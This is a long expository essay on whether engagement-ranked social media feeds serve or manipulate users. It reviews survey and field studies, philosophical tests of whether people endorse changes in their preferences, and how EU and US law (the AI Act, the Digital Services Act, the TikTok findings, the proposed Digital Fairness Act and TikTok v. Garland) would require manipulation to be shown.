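In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and co-authors surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform, yet participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall.

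The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common, and people's feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Many users apparently don't object to hostility towards their opponents. Milli and colleagues could greatly reduce the hostility by breaking ties in favour of milder tweets, but they chose that rule themselves rather than getting it from users. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so people may have had few civil tweets from the other side to approve of.

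In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' feeds with their general values. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. They described each participant's values using a standard set of 19, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified which of these values each post expressed, and the researchers estimated which ones made posts from followed accounts more likely to reach the ranked feed.

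They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Participants' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The results differed by party:

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
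|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication again found a negative correlation between the promoted values and Democrats' own, −0.20, but a slightly positive one for Republicans, 0.04.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts they object to, and in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The ranking would then show people more of what they object to, which would draw more replies. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it causally, and there were very few replies to study. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, which would mean about 65 of the 961 engagement events with labelled values. Stanford's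 (2026) account of the study reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table suggest the opposite.

A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of rejection than it seems. The ranking demoted posts that expressed caring and dependability, which people in most countries count among their most important values, so these few values could produce a negative correlation for many users. A user who values caring most may also still open X to read about a tax dispute.

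People can also choose the values themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users weight each value, and a program that reorders their feed to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, these feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. People recognised the reordered feed 76 percent of the time when it used one value and 63 percent when it combined several.

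### Time that people would rather not have spent

Survey answers have no consequences for the respondent, so economists prefer to observe choices that do. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants got a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Using the tool was optional, but 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they were unhappy with how much time they spent on the apps.

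A random subset of participants, some with the tool and some without, also earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The apps are therefore habit-forming. Using them more today makes a person want to use them more tomorrow, which makes any lapse in self-control more harmful. Allcott and colleagues used the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use.

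More than half of those 48 minutes come from the model's account of how habits build up, not directly from the effect of the limits. One of the model's assumptions is that habits fade at a constant rate. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger estimates. However, the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

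The average also hides large differences between people. The researchers' later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It points out that people can overuse a product and still benefit a lot from it, and that a habit may partly reflect learning to use something well.

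These results don't isolate the recommender's effect. Everyone in the experiment had the same apps with the same ranking, so the 31 percent includes messages from friends, web browsing and anything else people find hard to stop using. To find the recommender's share, researchers could offer the same limits to people with ranked feeds and people with chronological feeds, then compare how much each group restricts its use.

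### Wanting everyone to leave

Some people would not quit a platform alone but would like everyone to quit together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. TikTok users wanted $55 on average, and Instagram users $47. The researchers then asked about a plan in which all participating students at the same university, including the person answering, would deactivate their accounts. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users $6. The answers could have consequences, since the researchers might act on them.

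The two questions use different baselines. Let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using the app when a share X of others use it, and u(0, X) what the student gets from staying off it. Then

$$\text{individual value} = u(1,X) - u(0,X), \qquad \text{value of the app's existence} = u(1,X) - u(0,0)$$

Most studies assume that an app doesn't affect people who stay off it, which would make the two values equal. For TikTok, the first value is $55 and the second is −$24, so by this measure being left out while others keep using the app costs the average user $79 over four weeks. Most of the users who wished Instagram didn't exist but kept using it gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

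Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students who dislike these apps may have been keener to join. A general dislike of phones does not explain the result, though, because students put a large positive value on the existence of map apps.

The result depends on which question users are asked. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later brief, reports that 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for the joint deactivation, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46 percent would pay and 57 percent would prefer a world without it. Somebody could sensibly want a month's break with their classmates without wanting a world in which the app never existed, or the reverse.

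Bursztyn and colleagues stress that even fully rational people with perfect self-control can fall into such a trap. A fashion for expensive trainers could create one without any recommender or manipulation. Such traps still undermine a common defence of platforms, that people would leave if they objected.

### Asking before and asking after

These studies asked people about posts, values, time and whole platforms, but none asked whether people endorsed a change in their own preferences. To test that, a researcher would have to decide whether to ask people before or after their preferences changed.

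Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user could first check that the user was comfortable with the change, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The warning would have to be accurate, and no current method can achieve that. People can be poor judges of a taste they haven't acquired. A listener who finds jazz tedious may see no point in learning to like it. Asking beforehand also favours people's existing beliefs, because someone who is sure that a railway should be built is unlikely to agree in advance to be persuaded otherwise, however good the arguments are.

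Asking afterwards has the opposite fault, since the system has already changed the person who answers. Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to their circumstances adaptive preferences. Jon Elster illustrates them with the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If a feed shows Mara nothing but workplace quarrels for a year, she may come to love them and be pleased that she does. Someone might also report being satisfied after coming to judge conversations by the number of replies, an example of what C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

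Meta-preferences have the same problem. Ashton and Franklin expect them to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A new burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. But they concede that a recommender might first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their full approval, and say they don't know how hard this would be.

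Over a very short period, the two ways of asking agree. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one model to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 people. For 2,504 of them the two models would have picked different articles, and these were the results on seven-point scales:

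| | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Before: expected to be better off for the recommendation | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| After: enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| After: felt better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| After: felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People rated the ideal article about 0.7 points higher on making them feel better off, both before and after reading. So they predicted their own verdict well, at least for one article that was unlikely to change their tastes. Their verdicts before and after a year of such articles could differ.

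The word "ideally" may also have led people to describe preferences more admirable than their own. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People may say that an article on finance made them better off because such articles are meant to help them. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise said they wanted balanced and trustworthy news, which is a socially desirable answer, though they also mentioned entertainment. Offering people a choice that requires them to give something up, as the economists did, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

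### Full information and authenticity

A researcher could instead ask what people would want if they knew everything relevant, including how the system had influenced them and what it had left out. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want them to want it. Critics answered that learning all this would change the person, perhaps so much that Mara would have no reason to defer to her better-informed self. In practice a researcher could brief people on only a few important facts, and whoever chose those facts would have some influence over the answer.

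*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) helps identify which facts matter. Brown argues that being authentic requires at least two things. The first is acting on desires that one reflectively endorses, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His standard example of someone who fails to do this is the addict who wants to stop. Brown thinks recommenders undermine this first condition by learning from clicks. The second is understanding what those desires are, which a recommender can help with. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist called "sapphic". Asking her beforehand what she wanted to see would probably have prevented the discovery, and Brown accepts that giving users more control could make such discoveries rarer.

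Brown also accepts that people partly construct their deeper desires. In one example, an unhappy lawyer starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. If a question can prompt a new desire, a survey about meta-preferences may create some of the preferences it records. Mara's feed helped to produce her endorsement, but this can't be a decisive objection to it, because friends, parents and books produce endorsements too.

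A more useful objection is that an endorsement can depend on a mistake. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her family to resist it, but the system is showing her this content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah endorses the change in herself both before and after it happens, but she might not if she knew why she was seeing those posts. Brown therefore wants recommendations to come with explanations, including in what respect "users like you" are alike, but acknowledges that nobody can yet do this well for the most complex systems.

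Reflective desires don't always deserve priority over impulsive ones, though both Frankfurt's picture and the model of Kleinberg and colleagues prioritize them. A man brought up to think novels are a waste of time may feel guilty about every one he reads, and a feed that respected his meta-preferences would reinforce that upbringing by steering him away from novels.

### Which cases the tests separate

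Here are plausible answers for some of the changes that a recommender might cause in Mara, if a researcher asked her whether she endorsed each one:

| Change | Asked before | Asked after | Asked with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes to love jazz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She watches ten more hours of a series that bores her | No | No | No |
| Her interest in dieting becomes an obsession | No | Yes | No |
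| Good arguments turn her against the railway | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided clips turn her against the railway | No | Yes | Only if the railway is a bad idea |

All three ways of asking separate the jazz from the series. Asking afterwards fails for the diet. Asking before or after can't separate good arguments from one-sided clips, because beforehand people generally don't want to lose the opinions they have, and afterwards they generally approve of the ones they have acquired. Full information separates them only if the clips were wrong. If the railway is a bad idea, a fully informed Mara would keep her opinion even though she got it from one-sided clips.

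Asking users whether they endorse how the change happened would also help. Mara could approve of opposing the railway and still object to how she came to oppose it. But people also object to honest persuasion, for instance when an accurate report on farming spoils their enjoyment of meat. And they may approve of influence that some philosophers would call manipulative, such as a default that gets them to register as organ donors, or sound arguments from a politician who would have used bad ones if those had worked better. Endorsement is evidence about whether people have a complaint, which doesn't settle whether they were manipulated.

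A survey of the app's users would leave out other people in the population who are affected, such as the commuters who lose their railway. Nobody can identify which users the clips turned against the railway, but an experiment could avoid the need to. It would give some users a feed without the clips, then ask both groups how they would vote, before and after briefing them on the railway and on how the app chose what they saw. If the difference between the groups disappeared after the briefing, the effect of the clips had depended on people not knowing what they learned in the briefing. But the difference before the briefing is only half a percentage point, so the experiment would need an enormous number of users.

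## What the law requires to be shown

A regulator who suspects that the video app turned voters against the railway may be able to act without such a large experiment, depending on which law the regulator is enforcing. Each law has its own working definition of manipulation and its own standard of proof. The European Union has one law that bans manipulation by AI systems and another, which requires much less proof, that makes large platforms look for the harm they might do.

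### The manipulation ban in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. An investigator has to establish every element:

| Element | What could show it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A technique that works below awareness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Retraining the model without the suspected reward to see if its behaviour changes; asking users what they understood | The model, its training data and objective, design documents |
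| The objective or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | A randomised comparison of decisions with and without the technique, before and after a briefing | The company's own test results, or its cooperation in a new test |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | A comparison of the same groups' health, finances or wellbeing | Surveys or outside records linked to the test |

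The second element compares potential outcomes, because the distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Act doesn't specify a baseline for this comparison. It covers groups as well as individuals, so the average result of a randomised test might be enough, and nobody would have to identify the 200,000 people who turned against the railway. The company could still argue that half a percentage point is not a material distortion, or that the clips persuaded people without impairing their judgement.

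The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. They distinguish it from manipulation mainly by whether the influence is open and leaves people able to weigh the information and choose freely. A recommender therefore doesn't break the law merely by tailoring what it shows to each user's tastes. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

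Mara's series about the missing yachtsman would probably escape the ban. The ranking had the effect of keeping her watching, which can satisfy the second element even if nobody intended it. But unless a technique works below awareness, it must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and nobody at the company planned to exploit her. A court might infer a purpose from the app's design or its foreseeable effects. Even then, the Act's preamble mainly mentions damage to health and finances as significant harm, and a few weeks of lost sleep may not qualify. In the railway case, the ban would extend to commuters who never used the app, because it covers harm to other people, but losing a railway is not clearly the kind of harm required.

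### Deceptive interfaces

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has a simpler ban in Article 25. A platform may not design, organise or operate its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An investigator doesn't have to prove harm or purpose. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either, since the article mentions making a service harder to leave than to join, which users notice.

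Existing experiments fit this rule fairly well. A company, or a researcher with a browser extension, could randomly assign people to one of two designs and compare their choices. The investigator would also have to ask people what they understood and what they had meant to do, because a difference in choices would not be enough. The online search experiment, for instance, changed what people clicked on without showing that any order of results had deceived them.

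*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices. This is a large exception because the directive covers much of what companies do to consumers.

### A duty that needs no victim

Article 34 of the DSA applies only to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The video app has 40 million users in one EU country, so it would need another 5 million elsewhere in the EU to be covered. The central duty of covered services is to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that come from their design, functioning or use, including their algorithms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects"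 on elections and civic discourse, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires the services to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks.

A company breaks these rules if it assesses a risk badly or does too little about it, even if nobody has been hurt yet. This duty suits influence on whole populations because nobody can identify the voters who switched, and the people harmed most may not be users. The investigator has to show that the effect was foreseeable and that the company didn't look for it properly or didn't respond to it.

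An effect can be foreseeable without being statistically significant. Suppose the company shows the angry clips to about 31,000 people, withholds them from as many others, and finds that the clips lower support for the railway by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. That result is not significant, but if there is no other evidence, it makes a fall in support more than eight times as likely as a rise. A company that recorded it as "no effect" would struggle to argue that it had assessed the risk diligently.

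The best evidence would come from a long-term holdout, which only the platform can run. The DSA gives outsiders a possible baseline by requiring the largest platforms to offer, as an option, a recommender that is not based on profiling. Researchers would have to pay a random group to switch to it, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

### The findings against TikTok

The European Commission enforces these duties, and in 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, none of which is final. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, lists findings on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July, and the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed in November.

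The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thinks TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It relied on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts, and its announcement mentions no experiment on TikTok's users.

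This kind of evidence can support a charge of poor assessment, but it is weak support for the claim that TikTok makes people use the app compulsively, because someone who opens it at 2 a.m. may work nights. TikTok could run a better test itself by offering a random group of users the kind of time limits that Allcott and colleagues used.

The November findings concern the recommender more directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a certain type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Researchers could check from outside whether the feed responds this way, using automated accounts that linger on certain videos. Harm is harder to show, because a long run of sad videos may only reflect a sadness the user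 already had. To test for it, TikTok could break up such runs for a random group of users and compare their mood with other users' some months later.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made anyone sad. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, which gives the Commission some help. Officials said that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before.

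The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue.

### Researchers' access to data

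Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to get platform data, which the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For other data, a national regulator must first vet them and then request the data on their behalf.

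The vetted route has been slow. It opened on 28 October 2025, and by 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference that they had not approved any by mid-September. Applicants must work at academic institutions, study a systemic risk, and ask only for data that they can't get any other way. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the first day and learned almost four months later that its application had failed five of the seven criteria.

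Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications made by the direct route, while TikTok approves about the same share. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' A/B tests, which would be far more useful than usage logs for measuring influence. But a right to data that a platform already holds doesn't let researchers order new tests, and the existing tests mostly measure engagement.

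### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so an investigator could show that an interface was likely to have this effect without showing that it did. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would apply to every trader with an online interface and would close the gap left by the DSA's exception.

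The proposal would also blacklist designs that are unfair in all circumstances. An investigator might need only a screen recording as evidence of such a design, because the legislators would already have decided that it is manipulative. A blacklist works less well for a ranking model, whose effect on Mara depends on what it has learned about her.

This law might cover Mara's late nights more easily than the AI Act would. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that consumer law protects. Watching part 31 could therefore count as one, even though she gives up only time.

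The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also classify books and television as addictive.

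ITIF is right that heavy use does not prove addiction, but a test with time limits could show whether people use an app more than they want to, without any diagnosis. The Commission's impact assessment also depends on whether they do. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, and an hour on an app is lost only if the person would rather have spent it on something else.

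### TikTok v. Garland

The US government's case against TikTok concerned what the platform could do in the future. A 2024 law required its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the American service or see it shut down. The government argued that China could obtain sensitive data on 170 million American users and could use its control of the recommendation algorithm to alter what they saw without being detected.

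The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, accepted both reasons. For the second, the government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The government relied instead on ByteDance's record of complying with Chinese demands to censor content elsewhere, and on a prediction that China would use TikTok in the same way.

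In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law based on data collection alone. The Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not rule on content manipulation and made no finding that TikTok had manipulated anybody. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome, welcomed the Court's refusal to endorse the manipulation argument. He wrote, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court also set aside the government's classified evidence. Even on data collection, it did not require proof that China had obtained anyone's data through TikTok, only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

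Performative power would be a natural way to measure the government's second concern, because it concerns what a firm could do. Proving actual manipulation would be harder. The Court noted that TikTok already promotes and demotes some content for business and other reasons, so an odd ranking would not by itself reveal a foreign government's influence. An investigator would need the ranking model, the data it used for each user and a record of manual changes. The investigator could then rerun old rankings and look for videos whose position the model doesn't explain. But if somebody had built a bias into the training data, the rerun would reproduce the original rankings and the investigator would not detect the bias.
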